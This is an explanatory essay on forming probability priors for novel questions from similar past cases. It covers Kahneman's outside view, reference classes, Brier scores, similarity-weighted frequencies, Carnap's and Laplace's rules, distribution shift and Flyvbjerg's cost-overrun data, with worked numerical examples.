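# Setting priors for novel questions from neighbouring known cases

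## What it means to set a prior from neighbouring cases

People often have to assign probabilities to questions without a direct precedent, such as whether a new kind of project will finish on time or how an AI system will behave in a job no such system has held. They look for similar past cases with known outcomes, called neighbouring cases, and estimate from those. The estimate is a prior, meaning a probability set before considering evidence specific to the question.

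In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a group of experts who knew of neighbouring cases but didn't use them in a forecast. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. All the estimates, including that of Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, were between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated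 their own team slightly below average.

The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book. In one account by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, no one at the meeting questioned whether Fox's figures were relevant, although the participants knew the logic of forecasting professionally, and the group just stopped discussing the figures.

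The close match between Fox's range and the eight years proves little. Kahneman calls it "surely a fluke", and the figures came from one man's memory. Kahneman argues more generally that a well-chosen set of similar projects shows roughly where the answer lies, and can show that a plan-based forecast is far off. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explain why plan-based forecasts underestimate how long projects take. A building opens on time only if there are no strikes, no late deliveries and no freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of occurring, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The completion times of past projects already include the delays from such mishaps, so a forecaster can learn from those times without listing the mishaps.

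### The basic terms

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the outcome of a new one, and a base rate is the frequency of an outcome within that class. Fox's reference class was teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and its base rate of failure was about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a base rate is different from a prior, which is the estimate that someone's reasoning starts from. Fox's 40% would have been a prior if the team had started from it, but it came up after everyone had settled on an answer.

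Evidence about the particular case then moves the estimate away from the prior, by an amount that depends on how well such evidence has predicted outcomes before. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher whose impression of a manuscript suggests sales of 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. Suppose the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 means guesswork and 1 means perfect prediction. The corrected forecast moves 0.6 of the way from the average to the publisher's impression, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

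Applying a count of old cases to a new one also requires assuming exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases, including the new one, carries no information. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate this with draws from an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportion. The order of the draws is uninformative, but each ball helps predict the next because it gives evidence about the mix in the urn. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities for an endless exchangeable sequence are the same as if someone had picked the urn's composition at random from a prior and then drawn balls from it, putting each one back. The actual composition is fixed but unknown, so exchangeability is a judgment about what one knows, and a single extra fact can undo it. Fox's remark that the team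 was a little weaker than the others was already a reason to treat it differently.

Interpolation means estimating a new case from known cases that surround it, so the estimate stays within the range of their outcomes. Any weighted average of the completion times Fox remembered lies between seven and ten years, however much each past case is weighted for its similarity to the new one. Extrapolation means estimating a case beyond the known ones, usually by continuing a trend. The team extrapolated when it projected the pace of its first two chapters, which were easier than the rest.

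It is hard to tell whether known cases surround a new one when the cases have many features. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a case as interpolation only if it falls within the convex hull of the data. In two dimensions, the hull is the outline of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. They argue that with more than 100 features, new cases almost never fall inside it. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Given 99 known cases, a new one from the same source has a 2% chance of being the highest or lowest on any one feature. Across 100 unrelated features, its chance of staying within the observed range on all of them is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, and the hull is a stricter test than that. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*,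 replied that most test cases do lie inside the hull when it is measured in the last internal layer of typical networks. He also found that closeness to the training cases tracks accuracy better than being inside the hull does, so closeness is more useful to check when choosing neighbours.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they state. The usual overall measure of probability forecasts, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believed. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the modern version, which is the average squared difference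 between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

Brier's own example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Someone who knew the base rate but could not tell one occasion from another would say 30% every time. Each rainy occasion then costs (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and each dry one 0.3² = 0.09, so the score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, so they contained real information beyond the base rate. (Brier's published figures are twice as large, because he added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain".)

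If the true chance is q, stating p instead adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score, where lower is better. Forecasters therefore do best on average by stating the chance they believe, and small errors add little. Calling a 10% risk 20%, for example, adds 0.01. But a low score does not establish calibration. If an event happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.05 on average but never warns that the event is coming, while one who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25. Hoessly therefore advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population and context.

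Only a long run of questions, not a single outcome, can show which way of forecasting is better. In the textbook case, the team had never considered failing, which amounts to giving failure a probability of 0%. The book was finished, so on that question the team scores a perfect 0 and Fox's 40% scores 0.16. But on whether the draft would be ready within two and a half years, the team scores close to 1 and a forecast from Fox's cases scores close to 0.

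### Three ways a question can be new

When a novel question combines familiar features in a new way, the risk is misjudging how they interact. For example, a driver knows that the trip to the coast takes 60 minutes on an ordinary day, 70 in rain and 90 on a holiday weekend, but has never driven it on a rainy holiday weekend. Averaging the rain and holiday times gives 80 minutes, which is surely too low because the holiday trip takes 90 even in dry weather. Adding both delays to the ordinary time gives a more sensible estimate of 100, but this will be too low if rain adds a longer delay on a packed road than on an empty one.

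Businesses face the same problem. In a 2003 article quoted in the textbook chapter *The outside view*, Lovallo and Kahneman imagine a manager planning a plant to make olefins, a group of basic chemicals, with a new processing technology. Other kinds of chemical plant that were also built around new technology may be a better comparison than existing olefin plants, the natural choice, because the newness could affect the outcome more than the product does.

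**A feature value beyond the observed range.** One published forecast fitted straight lines to past Olympic 100-metre times and predicted that women would overtake men in 2156. The teaching website Calling Bullshit objects that a falling straight line must eventually reach negative times. It also reports that the results of the next three Games all fell within the forecast's margins, though the fit was better for men than for women. Extrapolating slightly beyond the known range did little harm here, but that doesn't justify extrapolating 150 years beyond it.

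In machine learning, covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Those night images are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different source than the known cases. Covariate shift can also be much milder. If lorries become more common on a road that always had some, a forecaster can give the old lorry cases more weight.

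There are no old cases to reweight beyond the observed range. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the old relation is undefined there, because any values assigned to it would be consistent with the data. No number of daytime images or past races can therefore test the assumption that the relation "stays the same" at night or in 2156. Chen and Xia avoid this problem by pairing new inputs mostly with nearby old ones and measuring how much their outcomes differ. This requires some outcomes from the new situation, which someone facing a novel question usually doesn't have.

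Two households with the same income and number of children can differ in whether they receive food stamps because they live in states with different eligibility rules. This example from *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) is a concept shift, meaning that the relation between input and outcome changes even for inputs that look familiar. The relation can also change over time. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* notes that a hospital may alter its procedures, so that patients who arrive in much the same condition as earlier ones fare differently. When such a change lasts and earlier cases no longer represent later ones, it is a regime change.

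This is the hardest kind of novelty to notice, because nothing about the new case looks unusual. Whether it arises also depends on what the records contain. If each state's eligibility rule is added to the household data, households alike in every respect, including the rule, now get the same result. Reddy and colleagues trace many shifts to such hidden causes, which can change the mix of inputs and their relation to the outcome at the same time. In one of their experiments, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward, so a forecaster who pooled those cases would get even the direction wrong. The danger is greatest where cases are rows in a table with a few recorded features. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changed relations as prevalent in such data, whereas in image recognition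 a changed mix of inputs is more common, because people label a given kind of picture consistently.

Real events are rarely easy to sort into these kinds. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from a widely used program that flags patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. From three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to three weeks after, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and this change in mix can explain why a larger share of them set off alerts. But many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infection, and a patient with the same data as before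 might now have needed different treatment. The researchers did not measure the program's accuracy, so their counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### What an estimate from neighbours has to settle

Anyone who sets a prior from neighbouring cases has to decide which cases count, how wide the uncertainty should be, and whether the relation found in those cases still holds for the new question.

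In a 2023 interview that Conversable Economist excerpts, Kahneman called the choice of cases "pretty obvious" for the textbook. But he said there is no single answer for a new film, which could be compared with the director's earlier films or with others of the same genre. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem.

Without help, people tend to set their ranges too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside more than 25% of the time, so the ranges' coverage, meaning how often they contain the true answer, is below 75%. Coverage is worse for unfamiliar quantities. Their respondents missed the air distance between London and Tel Aviv 15% of the time and the nearly equal distance between New Delhi and Peking 28% of the time. They gave wider ranges for the Asian route because they knew less about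 it, but not wide enough. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception. Their ranges missed about as often as they should, which Kahneman and Tversky attribute to constant repetition and prompt feedback, neither of which is available for a question without precedent.

Forecasters can easily overlook whether the old relation still holds. Kahneman and Tversky observe that experts estimating a firm's revenue tend to assume normal conditions without mentioning it, and will say if pressed that otherwise "all bets are off". A range built on that assumption covers only part of the uncertainty. Close agreement among the neighbouring cases does not reduce the rest, because they all predate any change. Every team Fox could remember finishing had taken between seven and ten years, and that range would have been just as narrow if the ministry had rewritten its rules for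 new textbooks the week before he was asked.

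## Turning similar past cases into a probability

After choosing which past cases to use, which is itself hard, a forecaster still has to turn their outcomes into a probability. Simple counting gives close and remote matches equal weight. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) starts with the example of a physician who must state the probability of each possible result of a treatment for a new patient. The physician has plenty of records, but the earlier patients differ from this one in age, gender, heart condition and much else, and few, perhaps none, match on everything.

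Their solution is to count every past case and to give similar ones more weight. Each case gets a similarity weight, a positive number for how much it counts towards the estimate. Then

probability of an outcome = (summed weights of the past cases that had it) / (summed weights of all past cases)

or, writing s(x, xⱼ) for the similarity between the new case x and past case j, the sum of s(x, xⱼ) over the cases with that outcome, divided by the sum over all of them. If every case has the same weight, this is the base rate. If exact matches have weight 1 and all other cases 0, it is the frequency among exact matches. Everything between those extremes trades the relevance of the cases against their number.

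A convenient weight is e^(−distance), which equals 1 at distance 0 and shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each further unit. Suppose three past cases are at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the new one, with outcomes yes, no and no. Their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so the probability of yes is 1/1.50, or about 0.67. This falls between the base rate of 0.33 and the exact-match frequency of 1. The result depends heavily on the unit of distance. Doubling all three distances raises the estimate to 0.87, and halving them lowers it to 0.51.

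### What the axioms require

Billot and colleagues derive the formula from two axioms about how beliefs should depend on records. One of them, invariance, is that the order of the records makes no difference. Recent cases can still count for more, because the date can be one of the recorded features.

Under the concatenation axiom, if one set of records gives a 20% chance of success and another gives 40%, the pooled records must give a probability in between. In *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009) use the example of a patient named Mary, who asks two doctors whether an operation is more likely to succeed than to fail. The doctors reason alike but have worked in different hospitals, and both say yes. If Mary sees no need for them to pool their records and reconsider, she is accepting the axiom.

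Anyone whose beliefs satisfy both axioms must be taking a weighted average. Each case alone leads to a probability for each outcome, and the belief from any collection of cases is the average of these probabilities, with a fixed positive weight for each case. The weights are unique apart from a common multiplier. The proof represents beliefs as points, which lie in a triangle when there are three possible outcomes. If the points for cases A, B and C are not on one line, the belief from all three must lie on the line between A's point and the point for B and C together, and on the line between B's point and the point for A and C together. These lines cross at only one point, which must be the belief from all three. Repeating the argument for other mixtures determines every belief.

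The proof fails when there are only two outcomes, because all the points then lie on a single line and no lines cross. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, use different axioms to cover yes/no questions. Wang (2019), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, extends the original theorem to situations where several past cases lead to the same probabilities, which the 2005 paper allowed but did not address.

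Billot and colleagues get from the general average to the formula above by adding two assumptions. The first is that swapping the names of the outcomes must swap their probabilities and change nothing else. The second, which causes a problem discussed later, is that an outcome that has never occurred must get probability zero.

They present the result as a way to form a prior. In the classic arguments for Bayesian reasoning, Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage explain why a consistent person should have a prior and revise it as evidence arrives, but this doesn't help someone who has none. Treating an analogy as evidence and updating on it doesn't easily solve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes that the similarities are usually part of what people already know, so there is nothing new to update on, and that a novel hypothesis may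 have no defined prior to update. It also describes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's more modest suggestion that an analogy can show that a hypothesis is serious enough to deserve an appreciable prior. The formula goes further by giving a number for that prior, provided that someone chooses the weights.

### Learning the weights from the cases

The axioms imply that weights exist but don't give their values. John Stuart Mill's proposal amounts to counting shared properties. If two things agree on nine of ten known properties, they have a 0.9 chance of agreeing on the next. The objection in the encyclopedia is that the ratio depends on how one lists the properties, and that people who argue from an analogy tend to list the similarities.

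Gilboa and colleagues propose estimating the weights from the records. They give each feature its own importance, so that a difference in age, say, can add more to the distance than a difference in body weight, and they use e^(−distance) as the similarity. To score a set of importances, they predict each past case's outcome from all the other cases and add up the squared errors. They choose the set with the smallest total. For yes/no outcomes, that total divided by the number of cases is the Brier score of the predictions.

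Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Second-Order Induction*, study a simple version in which each feature either counts or doesn't, and only cases that match on every counted feature have any weight. In one of their examples, children may judge cars by colour, while adults have learned that make is a better guide to quality. Suppose there are four cars, a red and a blue one of make A, both good, and a red and a blue one of make B, both bad, and each car's quality is predicted from the other three. If only make counts, the other car of the same make gives a perfect prediction every time, and the average squared error is 0. If only colour counts, the matching car is always of the opposite quality, and the error is 1. If both count, no car has a match, so the prediction defaults to 0.5 and the error is 0.25. If neither counts, all three other cars are used and the error is 0.44. Counting colour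 as well as make raises the error from 0 to 0.25 because requiring a closer match leaves no cases to learn from.

Suppose that both A cars came from an old factory and both B cars from a new one. Counting only the factory then fits the records as well as counting only the make. But for an A car from the new factory, one choice predicts good and the other bad, and the records give no reason to prefer either. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that such ties are typical when there are many features relative to cases. They also prove that finding the best set of features is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. They contrast car theft, which has many cases and a limited number of relevant features, with revolutions, where cases are few and historians can always propose another feature. Questions without precedent are usually more like revolutions. Two careful forecasters with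 the same records can therefore reach different priors, which weakens the claim of Gilboa and colleagues that estimated weights make the probability objective.

Estimating the weights also undermines the argument for the formula. Suppose two hospitals' files each give a 30% risk for a patient with high blood pressure, but neither file is large enough to show that blood pressure matters. The merged file might be large enough, in which case the weights would change and the estimate could jump to 50%, which would violate the concatenation axiom. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest updating the weights only at intervals, so that the axiom holds between updates, but they call this solution "rather awkward".

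In practice, the reason to trust fitted weights is how well they predict past cases held out of the fitting. This is a reasonable test for a new case that resembles the old ones. But the held-out cases come from the same records as the cases used to predict them, so a low error is little evidence that the weights will work for a new case unlike those in the records.

### Why the formula understates departures from the record

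If an outcome has never occurred, no past case contributes to its probability, so the formula gives exactly zero. Billot and colleagues concede that the formula can be extreme when records are scarce, since a lone past case gives its outcome a probability of one. They think zero may be acceptable for an unseen outcome in a large database, and add that people may not have conceived of such an outcome.

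Giving unseen cases a probability of zero can fail badly even with abundant data. Lee (1997), in *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, reports an estimate based on 350 million words of English text. In new text from the same source, 14% of all three-word sequences would be absent from those 350 million words, even though each such sequence is very rare. Evidence also can't correct a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence.

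Lee addresses this by also using similarity between outcomes. If "Grill doctoral nominees" has occurred and "nominees" is used much like "candidates", then "Grill doctoral candidates" should get some probability. Giving unseen outcomes zero probability was an extra assumption, and the two axioms allow this change because a single case may spread its probability over several outcomes.

Dropping that assumption solves only part of the problem. Suppose every past case reserves 2% for outcomes nobody has seen. The average is then 2% whether there are three cases or three thousand, although a long record without surprises should make surprises seem less likely. Concatenation causes this, because pooling two files that each lead to 2% has to give 2%. The estimate therefore depends only on the proportions of the evidence, not the amount.

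The estimate can also fail to reflect how distant the past cases are. If the three cases in the earlier example were at distances 10, 11 and 12 instead of 0, 1 and 2, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the factor would cancel. The probability of yes would still be 0.67, even though none of the cases would be an exact match any more. Other methods, such as Gaussian processes, let the uncertainty widen with distance.

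Another limit of the formula is that it cannot extrapolate a trend. Gilboa and colleagues imagine many cases at each of x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the event happened 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time respectively. The obvious estimate for x = 5 is 50%, but with equal numbers of cases at each point and e^(−distance) as the weight, the formula gives 35%. Other weights can bring the estimate closer to 40%, but no weighted average of these rates can exceed 40%. With the e^(−distance) weights, the estimate stays at 35% even at x = 8 or x = 50. Logistic regression, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve, can follow the trend and gives about 55% at x = 5.

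Hiding cases one at a time would not reveal this problem. Each hidden case has plenty of other cases at the same x, so the predictions look good.

In their 2006 paper, Gilboa and colleagues trace the problem to their version of the pooling axiom. Suppose the records are five points on a straight line, with the value 1 at x = 1, 2 at x = 2, and so on up to 5, and the new case is at x = 6. Each point on its own makes 5 seem more likely than 6. The axiom implies that 5 is also more likely given all five points, which is plainly wrong. The linear pattern can be seen only by considering the points together, and the axiom rules out conclusions that depend on such patterns.

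The formula itself therefore causes the understatement, and neither more cases of the same kind nor better weights would remove it. If the rate had been falling, from 40% at x = 1 to 10% at x = 4, the formula would instead overstate the risk at x = 5. Whether the rate is rising or falling, the formula leaves out the possibility that the new case's rate lies outside the range on record.

### Analogy in Carnap's inductive logic

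The philosopher Rudolf Carnap began working on a logic of prediction in the 1940s. His system deals well with unseen outcomes and badly with similarity. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, gives its mature rule. If outcome i has occurred nᵢ times in n cases, its probability next time is

(nᵢ + αᵢ) / (n + the sum of all the α's)

where each α is a positive starting amount for one outcome. With three possible outcomes and every α equal to 1, three cases that all turned out A leave B with a probability of 1/6. After 300 such cases B still has 1/303. The chance of a surprise shrinks as the record grows but never disappears. The rule can do this because it violates concatenation. One case of A gives A a probability of 1/2, and so does another single case, but the two together give 3/5.

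Carnap's rule cannot account for analogy, however, because the probability of an outcome depends only on its own count and the total. Hesse, in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, found an even more serious defect in an earlier version. Suppose platinum has some property and we want to know whether rhodium, a very similar metal, has it too. If the metals are known to share some features and differ in others, the evidence from platinum leaves the probability for rhodium at its initial value of 1/2. Real cases nearly always differ in some respect, so anyone using the system would have to ignore part of the evidence to learn anything. Hesse showed that a later version fixes this by blending two ways of assigning probabilities, one that treats features as independent and one that treats each combination of features as a separate kind.

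Huttegger's own solution is to let cases of another type count at a discount β. For two types of case, the probability that the next case of type 1 has outcome i is

(nᵢ₁ + β nᵢ₂ + αᵢ) / (N₁ + β N₂ + the sum of the α's)

where nᵢ₁ and nᵢ₂ are the counts of outcome i in each type, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of cases. Suppose ten samples of platinum all conducted electricity well and nobody has tested rhodium. There are three possible outcomes (conducts well, poorly or not at all), every α is 1, and β is 0.5. The probability that rhodium conducts well is (0 + 5 + 1) / (0 + 5 + 3) = 0.75, and each of the other outcomes keeps 0.125.

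If the α's are zero, this becomes the similarity-weighted formula with two levels of similarity, 1 and β. Adding α's to that formula fixes two of its faults, because unseen outcomes get a positive probability and remote cases lose their influence. In the example with distances of 10, 11 and 12, an α of 1 for both yes and no lowers the estimate from 0.67 to 0.50, because the cases have almost no weight compared with the starting amounts. At the original distances, the estimate is 0.57. Somebody has to choose the α's, though, and the more novel the question, the more the answer depends on that choice.

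Huttegger's rule keeps the discount fixed as evidence accumulates. Suppose equal numbers of platinum and rhodium samples are tested over a long run, and all the platinum samples conduct well but only half the rhodium samples do. With β at 0.5, the estimate for rhodium settles at 2/3, however many rhodium samples there are. Huttegger defends this where some lasting common cause links the two types. Without such a cause, an analogy should influence the estimate at first and then give way to direct evidence. Fixed similarity weights also keep their influence permanently, so a forecaster who starts from neighbouring cases needs to reduce the weight of those cases as outcomes from the new situation come in.

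Carnap eventually gave up on defining analogy from the form of sentences alone and turned to spaces that represent what predicates mean. *Analogical reasoning* (Douven, Verheyen and colleagues, 2025) develops that approach and tests it on existing data. In *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, Gebharter and Osimani (2025) found that in one model of analogy, believing two systems to be more alike can reduce the support that evidence from one gives to a hypothesis about the other. They also built a second model in which support always rises with similarity, and argue that the two models describe different kinds of inference.

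### Adding rules to the cases

None of these additions lets the estimate follow a trend. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that each past case should support both its own outcome and any general rule it nearly fits. In their example, the cases at x = 1 to 4 would all support the rule that the rate is 10% times x. At x = 5, this rule gives 50% and the average of the cases gives 35%, so a forecaster who weighted the two equally would estimate about 42%. This is higher than any recorded rate.

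This removes the ceiling but has the same extrapolation risks as the line through the Olympic sprint times, so the weight given to the rule has to depend partly on what we know about why the rate rises. Gilboa and colleagues add that the set of permitted rules must be limited, because with enough freedom some rule will fit every past case perfectly and predict badly.

A forecaster can also average changes instead of levels. The 2006 paper describes how to forecast a quarterly growth rate by finding earlier periods with a similar recent pattern of growth and averaging the growth that followed. This method can follow a steady rise in the level, because it adds a typical step to the latest value. In the example above, every step was 10 percentage points, which gives 50% at x = 5. The forecast step still can't be larger than the largest step on record, so the method can't predict a sudden jump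 bigger than that. Neither repair gives any probability to a kind of outcome nobody has seen, unless the rule itself predicts one, so doing that still requires something like Carnap's α's.

### Cases that cause one another

Gilboa and colleagues think their method cannot answer one kind of question, such as an investor's question about the chance of another war in the Middle East within a year. It is unclear what counts as a case, since a war may last several years, or several may occur in the same year. A more serious difficulty is that earlier wars affect later ones. Armies and governments learn from them, and achieve some goals while leaving others unfinished.

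Other patients' results are evidence about a patient's chances in an operation, but they don't normally change those chances. (They might if her surgeon had just failed in an operation and faced a lawsuit over it.) A war is evidence about the chance of the next one and also changes that chance. Three recent wars could mean that the region is prone to war or that all sides are now exhausted, and the weighted count is the same either way. A similarity weight can reflect how relevant a past war is, but not how that war affected the present situation.

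Recording the previous case's outcome as a feature, as in the growth forecasts, can capture simple dependence of this kind when there are many cases. But there are few wars, and earlier ones influence later ones through particular decisions and grievances. Gilboa and colleagues consider combining their method with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, and using past cases to estimate the probability on each link. They doubt that this or any other approach can yield a probability for such a war that most reasonable people would accept.

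## Choosing the comparison cases, including for events that have never happened

A reference class is the simplest way to weight cases by similarity, since cases inside it count fully and cases outside it are ignored. The forecaster only has to choose the boundary, but there are usually many possible choices. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of notes for a forecasting course, uses the example of whether Joe Biden, then 288 days into his term, would still be US president in November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Excluding the five presidents who had left office by day 288 gives 49 out of 53, or 92%. Mortality tables for people of Biden's age, 78, give about 85%.

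These classes roughly agree, and Biden was still president on the date. No earlier president had held office at 78, so the obvious refinement, a class of presidents who were both that age and that far into a term, is empty.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that any case belongs to many classes, that the outcome is more frequent in some than in others, and that nothing about the case picks out the right one. Philosophers had mostly treated this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Hájek argues that versions of the main rival accounts have the same problem, including those that treat a probability as someone's degree of belief. A forecaster who calls 85% a personal opinion still needs a reason for basing it on mortality tables rather than on the careers of earlier presidents.

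The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Often, though, two classes overlap and neither falls within the other, as with presidents and 78-year-olds. Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could settle such cases and that the only remedy was to collect data on the overlap. For a novel question, there are usually too few data on the overlap to do this.

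The freedom to choose a class also lets a forecaster decide the answer in advance. The course notes describe an article on the 2016 US election that put Donald Trump in a class of candidates who were good with the media but could never be president. By definition, nobody in that class had ever won, so its base rate was 0%, which the article raised to 3% because Trump was polling well. To avoid this problem, the notes recommend using the simplest classes available, or averaging over many so that no single choice dominates.

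### Forecasting from large classes

Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 article, which *The outside view* quotes at length, gives a five-step procedure. Forecasters first choose a class that is large enough for statistics but still comparable to the project, then record how its outcomes were distributed. In the article's example, films comparable to a new one sold $40 million of tickets on average, but 10% sold less than $2 million and 5% sold more than $120 million. Next, forecasters guess where the new film falls in that distribution, say at $95 million. They estimate how well such guesses have matched results, as a correlation between 0 and 1, and finally move the guess towards the average, as in Kahneman and Tversky's example of the publisher.

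The article's figure of $62 million for a correlation of 0.6 looks like a mistake. Moving 0.6 of the way from the average to the guess, as the publisher did, gives 40 + 0.6 × 55 = $73 million. The printed formula instead moves 0.6 of the way from the guess to the average, so forecasters with perfect foresight would have to discard their guesses, while those with none would keep theirs unchanged.

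People need a procedure like this because a single vivid case easily outweighs a base rate. *The outside view* describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan (2004), who asked people to choose between treatments for an invented disease. 90% of people chose a treatment with a 90% success rate when it came with a story about a patient who did well, but only 39% chose it when the patient in the story did badly. For a treatment with a 30% success rate, the figures were 78% and 7%.

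The best-known evidence on large classes comes from Bent Flyvbjerg's studies of big construction projects. In 258 transport projects across 20 countries, costs exceeded estimates by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, after allowing for inflation. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports no improvement over 70 years and recommends correcting new estimates using the record of the relevant class, a method called reference class forecasting. An official with a $1 billion estimate for a railway would expect to pay about $1.45 billion. If the line ran mostly through a tunnel, the official might use the tunnel class and expect to pay $1.34 billion. The reference class problem remains, but choosing the wrong class leads to a much smaller error than using the original estimate.

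Individual projects vary widely around these averages, so an official also needs the distribution to decide how large a reserve to hold. The pattern also holds in a later collection of 2,062 public projects built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013, where costs ran over and benefits fell short on average in every type of project. Flyvbjerg told the construction magazine ENR, in *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*, that people kept making the same errors because they had the same brains and the same biases in 2013 as in 1927.

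Whether the errors will stay the same depends on what causes them. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, defend bias as the root cause against two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, and reject explanations such as changes to a project's scope. But Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, also complained that Lovallo and Kahneman underrate the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. Honest optimists will probably stay about as optimistic as before, but promoters who lower their cost estimates to win approval can lower them further once they know that officials add 45%, making that addition too small.

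The evidence that ordinary forecasts are biased is also much stronger than the evidence that using past cases corrects the bias in practice. *The outside view* cites a 2012 study of private equity investments in which forecasts from a class of past deals beat forecasts from a few familiar analogies. It also lists the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail among the projects whose planners used Flyvbjerg's data, but both went well over budget.

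### Laplace's rule and the choice of time unit

If an event has never happened, its base rate is zero in every class, however the forecaster draws the boundary. The classic correction is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After S occurrences in T trials, the probability of an occurrence in the next trial is

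(S + 1) / (T + 2)

This is Carnap's rule for two outcomes with both α's equal to 1. It follows from assuming that the chance per trial is constant but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any trials. Someone who has seen three sunrises and no failures should put 4/5 on a fourth. If a colleague was late to both of your first two meetings, the chance that they will be on time for the third is 1/4.

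Meetings and sunrises come in natural units, but most events do not. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake and ask for the chance of another quiet decade. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial without an earthquake. The chance of an earthquake in the next trial is then 1/3, so the chance of a quiet decade is 2/3. Another treats it as ten trials of a year each, and multiplies the chances for the ten years to come:

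11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or about 52%

Dividing the decade into N parts gives (N + 1) / (2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as the parts get smaller. The seismologists have the same record and rule, but they started from different assumptions. Before looking at any data, the one who counts in decades gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while the one who counts in years gave it 1/11, because the rule assigns a 50% chance of an earthquake to the first year. Counting in months would have made it 1/121. After ten quiet years their probabilities are close, but after a shorter record they would be further apart.

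A similar problem affects anyone who assigns 50% out of ignorance. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a model in which AI causes a catastrophe only if four safeguards all fail. Two of them are alignment (the AI has acceptable goals) and oversight (people can control the AI even if it doesn't). If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones fail, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The paper argues that alignment is a way of achieving oversight, so oversight should be split into two items. The same even odds give 12.5% with three safeguards and about 3% with five, so the estimate depends on how the safeguards are counted.

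Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on time units by treating time as continuous. They suppose that events arrive at a constant unknown rate, and they choose a prior for the rate that stays the same whether one measures it per month or per year. If S events occurred in a fixed period of length T, the chance of none in a further period t is

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

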